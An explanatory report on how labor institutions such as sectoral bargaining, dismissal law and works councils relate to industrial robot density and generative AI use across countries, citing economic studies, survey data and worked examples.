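# How national labor institutions shape the adoption of AI and its effects on workers

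## Coordinated and liberal economies, and how automation changes work

Labor institutions are the laws, agreements and organizations that govern how firms hire, pay, train and dismiss people. They differ a good deal among rich democracies. A German car worker has typically learned the trade in an apprenticeship, earns a wage that a union and an employers' association negotiated for the whole industry, and elects colleagues to a council that management must consult before reorganizing work. A worker in a non-union American plant usually has none of these. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether these differences affect how fast firms adopt new machines and who gains or loses when they do.

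The best-measured case of automation is the industrial robot, an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding or assembly. The newest is generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Either technology may affect incumbent workers (those already employed at a firm when it adopts the technology) differently from entrants (young people taking their first regular jobs).

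Four institutions recur in this research. Sectoral bargaining is wage bargaining between unions and employers' associations for a whole industry. Where it is absent, unions bargain with individual firms or employers set pay themselves. An apprenticeship is several years of paid training that combines work in a firm with vocational school and leads to a recognized certificate. Employment protection consists of rules that make dismissal slower, more expensive or open to challenge. Codetermination is workers' legal right to take part in a firm's decisions, through seats on its board or through a works council. The employees of a workplace elect the works council, which has legal rights to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent.

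### Two ways of running a market economy

These institutions tend to occur together. In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Hall and Soskice explained this pattern by looking at how firms settle wages, find skilled people, raise money, deal with suppliers and rivals, and get employees to share what they know. In a liberal market economy, firms do these things mainly through markets and individual contracts. In a coordinated market economy, they rely much more on lasting agreements among firms, unions and associations. Hall and Soskice counted six large liberal economies (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten coordinated ones, including Germany, Japan, Sweden and Denmark. The two types are ends of a spectrum along which real countries lie, and France, Italy and four other countries fitted neither type well.

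One of their examples is how firms respond when their country's currency rises and exports become more expensive abroad. British firms tend to pass the increase on to customers to protect their profits, while German firms tend to hold their prices and accept lower profits to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice attribute the difference to both finance and labor law. British firms need good current profits to raise capital and fend off takeovers, and they can lay people off if sales fall, whereas German firms have investors who will wait for returns and find layoffs difficult.

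Finance and labor law reinforce each other here, and Hall and Soskice think institutions usually do. They call two institutions complementary if the presence of one increases the returns from the other. Much of what a machinist at a German toolmaker can usefully learn, for example, concerns the firm's own machines and products and has little value elsewhere. Learning it makes sense for someone who expects to stay twenty years but not for someone who may lose the job next year, so job security encourages workers to acquire firm-specific skills. Workers with those skills notice small faults and suggest small changes, and secure workers can do so without fearing that they will eliminate their own jobs. The firm profits from the steady improvements, which gives it a reason to keep its workers through a slump, provided its lenders are patient. Sectoral bargaining also helps, because rivals that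 pay the same wage for the same skill find it harder to poach the workers the firm trained.

In the United States, by contrast, firms can dismiss workers easily, so employees do better to learn general skills that any employer will pay for. Workers with these skills move readily between firms and take their technical knowledge with them. A company that wants to try an entirely new product can therefore hire the experts it needs and let them go if the product fails.

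Hall and Soskice predicted from this that coordinated economies should do better at incremental innovation, meaning continuous small improvements to existing products and production processes. Liberal economies should do better at radical innovation, meaning entirely new goods, big shifts in product lines or major changes to how a firm produces. They tested the prediction with European patent data for 1983–84 and 1993–94. For each of thirty classes of technology, they subtracted its share of patents worldwide from its share of a country's patents. The German and American profiles were almost opposite. Germany specialized in machine tools, transport and mechanical engineering, and the United States in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. But this pattern rests on two countries that also differ in size, universities and military spending, and the patent counts cannot separate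 the effects of labor institutions from the effects of these other differences.

Applying the prediction to robots and AI requires some inference. Firms usually add a robot to an existing production line for a product they already sell, and someone has to fit it to the line and keep it running. That looks like incremental innovation, so coordinated economies should install robots readily and use them well. Campbell and Pedersen (2007), in *The Varieties of Capitalism and Hybrid Success*, even list adopting breakthroughs made elsewhere among the strengths that the theory ascribes to coordinated economies.

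The theory gives a less clear prediction for AI. Inventing AI is a form of software development, which Hall and Soskice place among the fields of radical innovation, so it should favor liberal economies. Using AI could favor either type. If the gains come from breaking up departments, hiring different people and dropping old product lines, American managers are freer to make those changes. If the gains come from many small adaptations by employees who know the work, and who will share what they know only if they won't lose their jobs by doing so, German and Swedish firms ought to do well.

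### Six countries

The table compares six countries. It simplifies heavily, and its columns on training, dismissal and representation largely follow Hall and Soskice's 2001 account.

| Country | Wage bargaining | Training | Dismissal rules | Worker representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mainly by industry; agreements cover about half of employees | Apprenticeships that unions and employers' associations supervise | Strict | Works councils and board seats |
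| Sweden | By industry, closely coordinated | Vocational programs, mostly in schools | Strict | Strong unions; board seats |
| Denmark | By industry, closely coordinated | Apprenticeships | Light | Strong unions; board seats |
| Japan | By firm, coordinated through a yearly wage round | Within the firm or its business group | Long-term jobs by custom in large firms | Company unions |
| United States | By firm; agreements cover about one worker in ten | General education, then training on the job | Light | Unions in a minority of firms; no works councils without a union |
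| United Kingdom | Mostly by firm or individually | General education, then training on the job | Fairly light | Unions in some firms; no general system of works councils |

Union membership, coverage by collective agreements and wage coordination are distinct. More than 60% of employees in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, compared with an average of 15% across the mostly rich democracies of the OECD, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. This is partly because union-linked bodies run unemployment insurance in those two countries. In Japan, collective agreements covered fewer than 20% of workers in 2018, according to the OECD's *Collective bargaining*. Yet Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, also at the OECD, group Japan with Germany, Sweden and Denmark as countries where smaller bargainers follow larger ones on wages.

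American law requires a workplace to have a union before it can have a German-style works council, even if the company wants one. Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger (2026), in *Collective Bargaining in Germany*, describe how Volkswagen tried to set up a council at its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2014. Business groups and Republican politicians campaigned against the union, and it lost the vote.

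### Mixed cases and uneven decline

Denmark mixes features of liberal and coordinated economies. It pairs easy dismissal with strong unions, and it supports people who lose their jobs with generous unemployment benefits and public programs for retraining and job search. The combination of easy hiring and firing with this support is called flexicurity, and *The Copenhagen Consensus* (Kuttner 2008) describes its aim as reconciling flexible jobs with secure employment. Campbell and Pedersen argue that Denmark's mixture did well, although it should do badly if institutions work well only when they match. On an index that runs from 0 for a thorough mixture to 1 for a pure type, Denmark scores 0.40, Germany 0.90 and the United States 1.0. Between 1996 and 2000, Danish productivity grew by 2.3% a year, about as fast as American productivity and twice as fast as German, and Danish incomes were far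 more equal than American ones.

The Danish case is enough to rule out the strong claim that mixed systems must underperform. It does not refute a theory of long-run performance, because it covers only five good years in one small country, and Germany in the 1990s was still paying for reunification. Campbell and Pedersen also grant that currency and budget policy contributed to the Danish success, and they do not try to measure how much. The case matters for technology because it suggests that workers might accept change for reasons other than job security at their current firm.

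In *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity*, the political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2014) distinguishes coordination from equality, which are often treated as one thing. She measured coordination by the power of employers' associations, cooperation between labor and management, and wage coordination. She measured solidarity by the reach of collective agreements, involuntary part-time work and youth unemployment. From the 1980s to the late 2000s, Germany and Japan stayed about as coordinated as before but became more divided between protected insiders and everyone else. Sweden and Denmark loosened some of their formal institutions but kept broad protection. German firms even began to ration apprenticeships, which had once been open to nearly all young people, and those who missed out fell behind.

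Recent German figures support her. Bellmann and colleagues report that the share of employees under a collective agreement fell from 68% in 2000 to 49% in 2023, and that only 13% belonged to a union in 2024. The fall overstates the change in pay-setting, since many firms outside the system still follow the industry agreement voluntarily. Counting them raises private-sector coverage from 35% to 60%, but these firms can ignore the next wage round. Works councils are even more unevenly spread. In 2010, 13% of full-time workers in the lowest-paid tenth had one at their firm, compared with 78% in the best-paid tenth, and the share in the lowest-paid tenth was the same in 2021. Comparing Germany with the United States therefore averages over German workers with very different protections, such as an engineer with every protection in the table and a cleaner with hardly any.

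### What automation does to the demand for labor

The theory of coordinated and liberal economies describes how firms behave, but it does not explain how machines affect the demand for workers. To explain that, much of the research on robots and AI draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and selling, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of these. The model orders tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point in this order, and people do the rest. Automation raises that point, so machines take over tasks that people did before. New tasks, such as database design or computer security, enter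 at the end where people have the largest advantage.

Automation then pulls the demand for labor in two directions. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production expands output and creates work in other tasks. New tasks raise demand as well. In simplified form:

**Change in labor demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + new tasks**

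Labor demand here means the total wage bill, the number of people employed times what they earn. A fall can therefore mean fewer jobs or lower pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not settle which, because that depends on how many people want to work and on imperfections in the labor market, neither of which they model. Labor institutions have much of their effect through these two factors. A firm may retrain its staff and hire fewer newcomers if dismissal is hard. When an industry agreement fixes the wage, a fall in demand is more likely to reduce employment than pay.

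American farming illustrates all the terms. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labor's share of the value that farms produced fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labor in the whole economy still rose as production and jobs shifted toward industry, which used more labor. New factory work also raised labor's share in industry from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks added back only 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in labor's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs do not explain, assuming that markets are competitive. This is a serious limitation for comparing countries with strong and weak unions, because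 if American workers' share fell in those decades because they lost bargaining power, the loss would appear in the estimates as displacement.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude, contrary to common fears, that brilliant machines threaten workers less than "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Suppose a firm's only cost is the wages of 100 employees at $50,000 each, or $5 million a year. A machine can do the work of 20 of them, whose wages total $1 million. Suppose also that the firm passes all savings on to its customers, and that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%.

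If the machine costs $950,000 a year, the firm saves $50,000, or 1% of its costs. Sales grow by 2%, and the firm needs about 82 workers instead of 100. If the machine costs $250,000, the firm saves 15%, sales grow by 30%, and it needs 104 workers. The machine displaces 20 people in both cases, so the difference in employment comes entirely from the productivity effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example of so-so automation, and they thought several uses of AI might also qualify. They were writing in 2019 about systems far weaker than today's, so each use needs to be tested again to see whether the label fits.

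Whether automation is so-so depends as much on wages as on the machine. If the same firm paid each worker $75,000, the $950,000 machine would save it more than 7% of its costs and would no longer be so-so. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where aging has made production workers scarce, than in the United States. Their explanation does not depend on works councils or apprenticeships, so it is a rival to any claim that German institutions reduced the harm.

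## Why some countries installed more industrial robots

If firms use robots mainly to improve existing production lines, coordinated economies should have more robots than liberal ones. The usual measure is robot density, the number of working robots relative to the number of employees. Most research uses counts from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' association, whose latest figures appear in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). The table shows these figures for ten countries, along with how Hall and Soskice classified each economy.

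| Country | Type of economy | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not classified | 1,220 |
| Singapore | Not classified | 818 |
| Germany | Coordinated | 449 |
| Japan | Coordinated | 446 |
| Sweden | Coordinated | 377 |
| Denmark | Coordinated | 329 |
| United States | Liberal | 307 |
| Switzerland | Coordinated | 294 |
| Canada | Liberal | 241 |
| China | Not classified | 166 |

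Four coordinated economies, Germany, Japan, Sweden and Denmark, have a higher density of industrial robots than the United States. But the United States ranks eighth in the world, ahead of the other six countries that Hall and Soskice called coordinated: Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland. It is also the only liberal economy in the top ten. Coordinated economies are common near the top of the ranking, but a country's type of economy doesn't reliably predict its robot density.

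The United States already trailed Germany and Japan in 2014. It had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, against 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea, according to *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2021). The average across the 60 countries in the paper's data rose from 0.6 in 1993 to 3.5 in 2014. Unlike the 2024 figures, these count workers in mining, construction and utilities as industrial, so comparing the two cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. Both sets of figures count a small robot the same as a large one.

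Robots cost about the same in the six large economies with price data (Presidente, 2022, *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*), so price is unlikely to explain these differences. Differences in what firms gain by installing robots are a more likely explanation.

### Compressed wages

Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that compressed wages, meaning a small gap between the pay of more and less skilled workers, give firms a reason to invest in equipment for the less skilled. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $20 an hour, and new equipment that costs $3 an hour would raise this to $25. If the worker and the firm bargain individually and split the output evenly, the equipment raises the wage from $10 to $12.50. The firm gains only $2.50, so it does not buy the equipment. If an industry agreement instead sets the wage at $13 whatever the worker produces, the firm keeps the whole $5 increase, so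 the equipment is worth buying.

This argument concerns machines that make less-skilled workers more productive. The level of pay matters more for machines that replace workers, because the firm saves more on each worker it replaces when wages are higher. But higher wages also raise the firm's costs, which can reduce its sales and therefore its need for equipment of every kind. According to *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023), wages above the market level speed up automation only if the greater incentive to replace workers outweighs the reduced need for equipment.

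The evidence on wages is limited. Presidente compared the growth of robot use in 35 OECD countries between 1995 and 2013. His estimates imply that a country where collective agreements covered 25 percentage points more of the workforce in 1994 added about 0.2 more robots per thousand workers over that period. That is a fair amount compared with the 2013 OECD average of 0.8 robots per thousand workers in the whole economy. But coverage is only a rough measure of how compressed pay is, and Japan combines low coverage with one of the highest robot densities in the world.

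### Employment protection

Strict dismissal rules could raise or lower robot use. They make hiring a long commitment, which favors buying a robot instead. But they also make it harder to save money by automating a job that someone already holds.

Suppose a robot costs €40,000 a year, lasts twelve years and does the work of an employee who costs €60,000 a year. A firm that can dismiss the employee at once saves €240,000 over the robot's life. If it has to keep the employee for two years and has no other useful work to offer, it saves only €120,000. The investment is also riskier, because in a slump the firm may have to pay for both an idle robot and staff it cannot lay off.

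Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto tested which effect was larger in *Robots and Labor Regulation* (2022), using data on eight broad industries in eighteen European countries and the United States from 2006 to 2016. For each country, they averaged its scores on nine features of dismissal law, each ranging from 0 for no protection to 1 for the most. France, for instance, scored 1 for legal restrictions on the grounds for dismissal, while Britain scored 0.5 and the United States 0.

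Robots spread more slowly where dismissal law was stricter. In an industry with typical capital intensity, a country 0.16 points stricter than another (one standard deviation) added between 2.7 and 4.4 fewer robots per thousand workers over the decade, depending on which other factors the estimate accounts for. This is large compared with the average increase of about 6. The difference came from rules that limit a firm's freedom to dismiss workers, while rules about procedure had no consistent relationship with robot use. This supports the idea that firms hold back from installing robots when they cannot realize the savings.

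The pattern was weaker in industries that use a lot of capital relative to their sales. In the most capital-intensive tenth of industries, with all controls included, the estimate was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Traverso and colleagues think strict dismissal law gives firms in these industries an additional reason to automate, which offsets its discouraging effect, because workers who can stop an expensive plant and run little risk of dismissal can push harder for higher pay.

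Their results are correlations across 109 combinations of country and industry. Dismissal law hardly changes from year to year, so they could not observe what happened after a country tightened or relaxed it. Together, dismissal law, capital intensity and their interaction account for only 5% of the variation in robot growth across these combinations.

### The hold-up problem

The bargaining power of workers in an expensive plant is an example of what economists call the hold-up problem. A firm pays for equipment first and bargains over wages afterward. If the equipment has little value elsewhere, the firm cannot recover the cost by selling it. Workers can then demand a share of the returns even though they paid none of the cost. A firm that expects this may not invest.

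Presidente describes the wage in this situation with a formula, which in words is:

**Wage = workers' bargaining power × (value of output − the part of the equipment's cost that the firm could recover)**

Bargaining power is a share between 0 and 1. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year and, with one worker, produces goods worth $180,000. If the firm could recover the machine's full cost, the firm and the worker would have $80,000 to divide. If it could recover nothing, they would divide $180,000, because the firm would lose the $100,000 whether or not it produced anything.

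| Workers' bargaining power | Cost of machine fully recoverable | Cost of machine entirely sunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Wage $24,000, profit $56,000 | Wage $54,000, profit $26,000 |
| 0.7 | Wage $56,000, profit $24,000 | Wage $126,000, loss $46,000 |

A firm that faces strong workers and sunk costs will not buy this machine, because it would lose $46,000. Suppose robots could produce the same goods without the worker for $170,000 a year. The firm would then make a profit of $10,000, which is less than the ordinary machine earns in the other three cases but better than a loss. It would automate to avoid bargaining with workers, even though the robots save little or nothing in real resources. This would be a clear case of so-so automation. Traverso and colleagues mention General Motors and Fiat, which automated heavily in the 1980s partly to weaken organized labor in their plants and ended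 up with more automation than was useful.

The argument holds only if robots do not create the same problem. Presidente points out that firms can reprogram robots for other tasks, sell them second-hand or rent them. This is less convincing for the work of fitting a robot to a particular line, because the firm cannot resell that work. The firm also still needs someone to keep the line running.

A more serious objection comes from the theory of coordinated economies. Hold-up happens when workers cannot credibly promise to leave the firm its share of the returns on an investment. A union that expects to deal with the same employers for decades has reason to keep such a promise, and sectoral bargaining moves the main wage negotiation out of the individual plant. Hold-up could therefore be least severe in countries like Germany and Sweden, where unions are strong but bargaining is coordinated.

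Presidente tested the argument with data on 18 industries in OECD countries from 1993 to 2015. He measured each industry's sunk costs by the share of its equipment that was bought second-hand in the United States in 1994, treating a lower share as a sign of higher sunk costs, and excluded the United States from the comparison. Motor vehicles and chemicals had the highest sunk costs and construction the lowest. He asked whether the difference in robot purchases between industries with high and low sunk costs was larger in countries with more labor-friendly institutions.

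In industries with sunk costs one standard deviation above average, constitutional labor rights, strong employee representation and wide coverage by collective agreements were each associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers a year. The average was about 0.5. Only the result for employee representation was significant at the 5% level. The fourth measure, union membership, showed no relationship. In countries with constitutional labor rights, total investment, by contrast, was about a quarter lower in industries with high sunk costs, as the hold-up argument predicts for equipment that needs workers.

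Finding more robots but less of other capital is the best evidence for hold-up, because a general tendency to invest more in these countries would have raised both. But the study compares industries within countries, so it cannot show whether labor-friendly institutions raise the total number of robots. Presidente says his estimates are not necessarily causal. Traverso and colleagues also find that worker protections go with relatively more robots in industries where firms have a lot of capital at stake.

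### Worker representation in European workplaces

Industry comparisons can hide what happens in individual firms. Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, a works council or another official body representing employees, and about 7% used robots.

Workplaces with a body representing employees were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots than others in the same country and industry. Most of this gap disappeared when Belloc and colleagues compared workplaces of similar size, age and ownership, since large plants are more likely to have both robots and employee representatives. With all their controls, the gap was 1.4 points, which is small but still a fifth of the average rate of robot use.

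Accounting for past strikes did not reduce the gap in robot use, which suggests that representation did not lead to robots through conflict. Where managers reported that representatives had at least moderate influence on recent decisions about working time, robot use was 3.9 points higher than in workplaces without representation. For training, the difference was 2.9 points. Where representatives had only slight influence on these matters, there was no clear difference. Belloc and colleagues conclude that representatives help firms reorganize work around new technology. It is also possible that installing robots increases representatives' influence, because it gives firms more training and scheduling to discuss with them.

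The positive relationship also appeared only where wage bargaining was relatively centralized. Belloc and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that representatives cause automation by raising wages, since plant representatives have little control over pay in these settings. The result also fits Acemoglu's argument about compressed wages and the objection to the hold-up argument. When wages are set at the industry level, a firm can discuss a new robot with its employees without negotiating over its profits.

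Italy provides a stronger test of cause and effect because employees there gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below this threshold should be alike in most other ways. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases, although it raised purchases of advanced digital tools, such as data analysis, by 6 points. Few firms of this size are likely to buy robots, so the result is weak evidence about car plants. Still, it gives no sign that representation deters firms from automating, and German data also show no reduction in robot adoption in plants with works councils.

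### Aging

The main alternative explanation is demographic. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that workers up to the age of about 55 do most of the manual work in factories. As a population ages, these workers become scarcer, their wages rise, and firms have more reason to replace them with robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Demographics and Automation" measures aging as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, from 1990 to the level forecast for 2025. Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across 60 countries. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that if the United States had had Germany's demographics, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

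Several findings support the view that aging led countries to install more robots. Countries that attract automated factories might also gain or lose young migrants, which would distort the comparison, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar results when they predicted aging from birth rates between 1950 and 1985. Aging was also associated with more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but not with more computers or hand-operated tools. Within the United States, areas that aged faster had more companies that specialize in installing robots. Differences in national institutions cannot explain this pattern, because federal labor law is the same in all these areas.

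Presidente directly compared aging and labor institutions as explanations for robot growth. The table shows how much of the variation in that growth each factor can account for, after allowing for income, population, schooling and the initial number of robots.

| Factor | 35 OECD countries | 46 rich and developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Aging | 33% | 23% |
| Constitutional labor rights | 29% | 16% |
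| Strength of employee representation in law | 26% | 17% |
| Coverage by collective agreements | 11% | 4% |
| Union membership | 2% | Less than 1% |

These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. With a different method, Presidente put the share for institutions at 10% to 34% and the share for aging at 31% to 75%, depending on the measure and the countries. Aging's share is larger with both methods. But when he also accounted for severance pay, minimum wages, labor taxes and unemployment benefits, labor rights were still associated with more robots, while aging no longer clearly was. Adding these factors reduced the sample to about 30 countries.

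Legal rights, such as a constitutional right to strike, explain differences in robot adoption much better than union membership and bargaining coverage do. This is odd because membership and coverage are closer to the power that unions actually have, so one would expect them to explain more if bargaining power drove automation. Constitutional rights may partly reflect something else that countries in continental Europe have in common.

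### The car industry and China

Some countries may have more robots partly because they have larger car industries, which use almost half of all robots in OECD countries. Suppose every country had 100 robots per thousand workers in car plants and 10 per thousand in other factories. A country with 10% of its factory workers in car plants would have 19 robots per thousand factory workers overall, and a country with 2% would have about 12. The first country would look far more automated, even though firms in the same industry made the same choices in both countries.

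Industry matters for robot use. In the data of Traverso and colleagues, the explained share of the variation rises from 13% to 40% once the estimate accounts for differences between industries. These figures describe variation across combinations of country and industry, for all eight industries, so they do not show how much of the gaps between countries is due to cars. Presidente's country comparison does not account for the size of the car industry, so some of what it attributes to labor rights or aging may be due to that instead.

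Countries differ in robot use even within car making, so their mix of industries cannot fully explain the gaps between them. Presidente reports about 5 robots per thousand employees in Irish car making, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. In 2013 the American car industry had 20 fewer robots per thousand employees than the German one. Electronics varies even more, with almost 80 per thousand in Japan and South Korea and 15 or fewer in other OECD countries. These differences help explain why South Korea, with large electronics and car industries and a rapidly aging population, has nearly three times Germany's robot density.

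China is a useful check on all these explanations. Its factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, and now have about 2 million, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Its manufacturing workforce is so large that it still ranks only 22nd in the world in robot density, the number of robots per manufacturing worker. But its density grew by 17% in a year, while Germany's has grown by about 5% a year since 2019. At these rates, China would catch up with Germany in about nine years.

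China has no independent unions, and any works councils or sectoral agreements it has give workers less leverage than German ones do. Yet it has automated quickly, so a country can do this without the institutions of a coordinated economy. An aging workforce, large car and electronics industries and government support for robot purchases are more plausible causes there. High robot density is therefore weak evidence that a country's unions or labor laws encouraged its firms to automate, though labor institutions may still have an effect among rich democracies.

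## Why AI use differs between countries

American factories have fewer robots per worker than German or Japanese ones, but American workers use AI more than European workers do. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed employed adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 people per country in mid-2025 and about 3,000 more in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their job. The European rates averaged 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

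The gap is wider when measured in working hours. Americans spent 5.2% of all their working time using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap also grew between the two rounds, as the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by 1.1 points or less in Germany, France and Italy.

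Britain does not fit easily into explanations based on the difference between liberal and coordinated economies. It has a liberal economy, but its workers use AI about as much as workers in Sweden and the Netherlands, which have coordinated ones. The exact levels of use are also uncertain. Figures for workers from the household survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, differ from those of Bick and colleagues by about 10 percentage points for Germany and 12 for Italy. These differences are as large as the average gap between Europe and the United States, although the two surveys rank countries similarly.

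### AI use by firms

Eurostat also asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight kinds of AI, from text mining to autonomous robots. The share using at least one rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of the results. The table's figure for Italy comes from that digest, and its other figures come from The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* and from Bick and colleagues.

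| Country | Type of economy | Firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Coordinated | 42% |
| Finland | Coordinated | 38% |
| Sweden | Coordinated | 35% |
| United States | Liberal | 34% (projection) |
| Germany | Coordinated | 26% |
| Ireland | Liberal | 20% |
| Italy | Mixed | 16% |
| Poland | Not classified | 8% |
| Romania | Not classified | 5% |

The American figure is a projection because, until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods and services. In early 2025, 7% of American firms did, compared with 4% of EU firms, and only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the United States. Bick and colleagues projected the share of American firms using AI for any business function from the relationship between the two measures in Europe. When the Census Bureau began asking about any business function, 17% of firms said they used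 AI, half the projected share. Bick and colleagues think the new question still misses some use because it does not list specific technologies.

These data do not show that American firms are ahead of Nordic ones. Three coordinated economies lead the table, while Ireland, a liberal economy, is at the EU average. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most Danish employers in AI-exposed occupations, where generative AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, have started chatbot initiatives. Fast adoption is evidently possible with strong unions and industry-wide bargaining. National income predicts the European ranking better than these institutions do, since firms in richer countries generally use more AI.

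### A lower cost of entry

Generative AI is much cheaper to try than a robot. A firm that buys a robot must also pay someone to fit it to a production line, and is then committed to it for years. Bick and colleagues report that a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus sales tax in Europe, and free versions are available in all seven countries they surveyed.

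If an employee costs a firm $25 an hour, the subscription pays for itself once it saves 48 minutes a month. AI users in the survey estimated that it saved them almost two hours a week. Small differences in price or wages should therefore hardly affect whether a firm tries AI, although they can determine whether a robot is worth buying. The hold-up problem should also matter less, because a firm can cancel a subscription and has little sunk cost for workers to bargain over.

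The low cost also changes who decides to adopt the technology. The economist Mert Demirer distinguishes two ways technology enters a firm (Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*). In top-down adoption, managers set a budget, buy the technology, connect it to the firm's systems and give workers access. This is usual for equipment with high fixed costs, such as steam engines and mainframe computers, and robots also fit this description. In bottom-up adoption, a worker finds a tool, tries it on a few tasks and tells colleagues about it. Managers learn about it later and either make it official or restrict it. Personal computers often arrived this way in the early 1980s, when some employees smuggled them into offices and claimed them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies."

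Employers had not formally introduced most of the AI applications that employees in Germany used, according to *Employees Use AI*, a summary by the research institute ZEW of a study it published. For that study, *Low barriers, high stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees and found that 64% used AI tools, but only 20% used them frequently. The 64% is far above the German rate in the survey by Bick and colleagues, probably because "AI tools" covers more than generative AI.

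Workers whose employers formally introduced AI used it more often, received more training and perceived larger productivity gains, but formal introduction did not widen access. German employers therefore seem to matter more for how intensively people use AI than for whether they use it. This fits the data on hours of use, where Germany trails the United States by much more than in the share of workers using AI.

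Trying AI costs little, but reorganizing work around it may be expensive. In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Adam Blandin compares AI to electric motors, which were widely available in the 1880s but brought large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, factories replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

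A firm cannot recover the money it spends on this kind of reorganization, and it may have to move people between jobs or dismiss them. If labor institutions slow AI adoption, they probably do so at this stage rather than when the firm first buys a subscription.

### The mix of workers and firms

Some of the gap in AI use between Europe and the United States is due to differences in their workers and firms. Across the seven countries, AI use is 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among people up to age 45 than among older people. It is also higher in computing jobs and large workplaces. A country with more graduates and software companies would have more AI users even if otherwise identical workers used AI at the same rate everywhere.

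Bick and colleagues measured this with a standard method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap in two:

**Gap in AI use = part due to a different mix of workers and firms + remaining difference between similar workers**

Suppose education is the only characteristic that matters, and that 55% of American graduates and 30% of other American workers use AI. If half of American workers are graduates, the national rate is 42.5%. Suppose also that in a European country, 30% of workers are graduates and the national rate is 32.5%, 10 points lower than the American rate. Applying the American rates for each education group to the European mix of workers gives 37.5%, so the difference in education explains 5 points of the gap. The other 5 points arise because European workers use AI less than Americans with the same education.

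The real calculation covers education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size at once. The average gap for the six European countries was 10.9 points, and the mix of workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and workplace size accounted for two-thirds of those 6.1 points, and age, education and sex for the other third. In the podcast, Blandin gave a lower estimate of between a third and a half of the gap.

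Individual countries differ widely from the average. In Sweden, the workforce mix accounts for the whole gap, so a Swedish workforce with the American mix would use AI about as much as the American one. Bick and Blandin's group notes in the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) that a large share of the gap remains unexplained in Germany, France and Italy. Britain's mix is more favorable to AI than the American one, so adjusting for it makes Britain's shortfall larger.

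Labor institutions may partly explain the differences in AI use that are due to each country's mix of occupations, industries and education. Hall and Soskice argued that such institutions helped Germany specialize in machinery and the United States in software, and specialization determines which occupations and industries a country has. Countries that train many young people through apprenticeships may also have fewer graduates. The decomposition cannot test either possibility because it takes the mix as given.

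### Employer encouragement

Bick and colleagues asked whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, gave them AI tools or trained them in using AI. Encouragement was the best predictor of use. Among workers who received neither tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. Tools made a smaller difference. Among workers who had tools but neither encouragement nor training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once encouragement and tools were taken into account.

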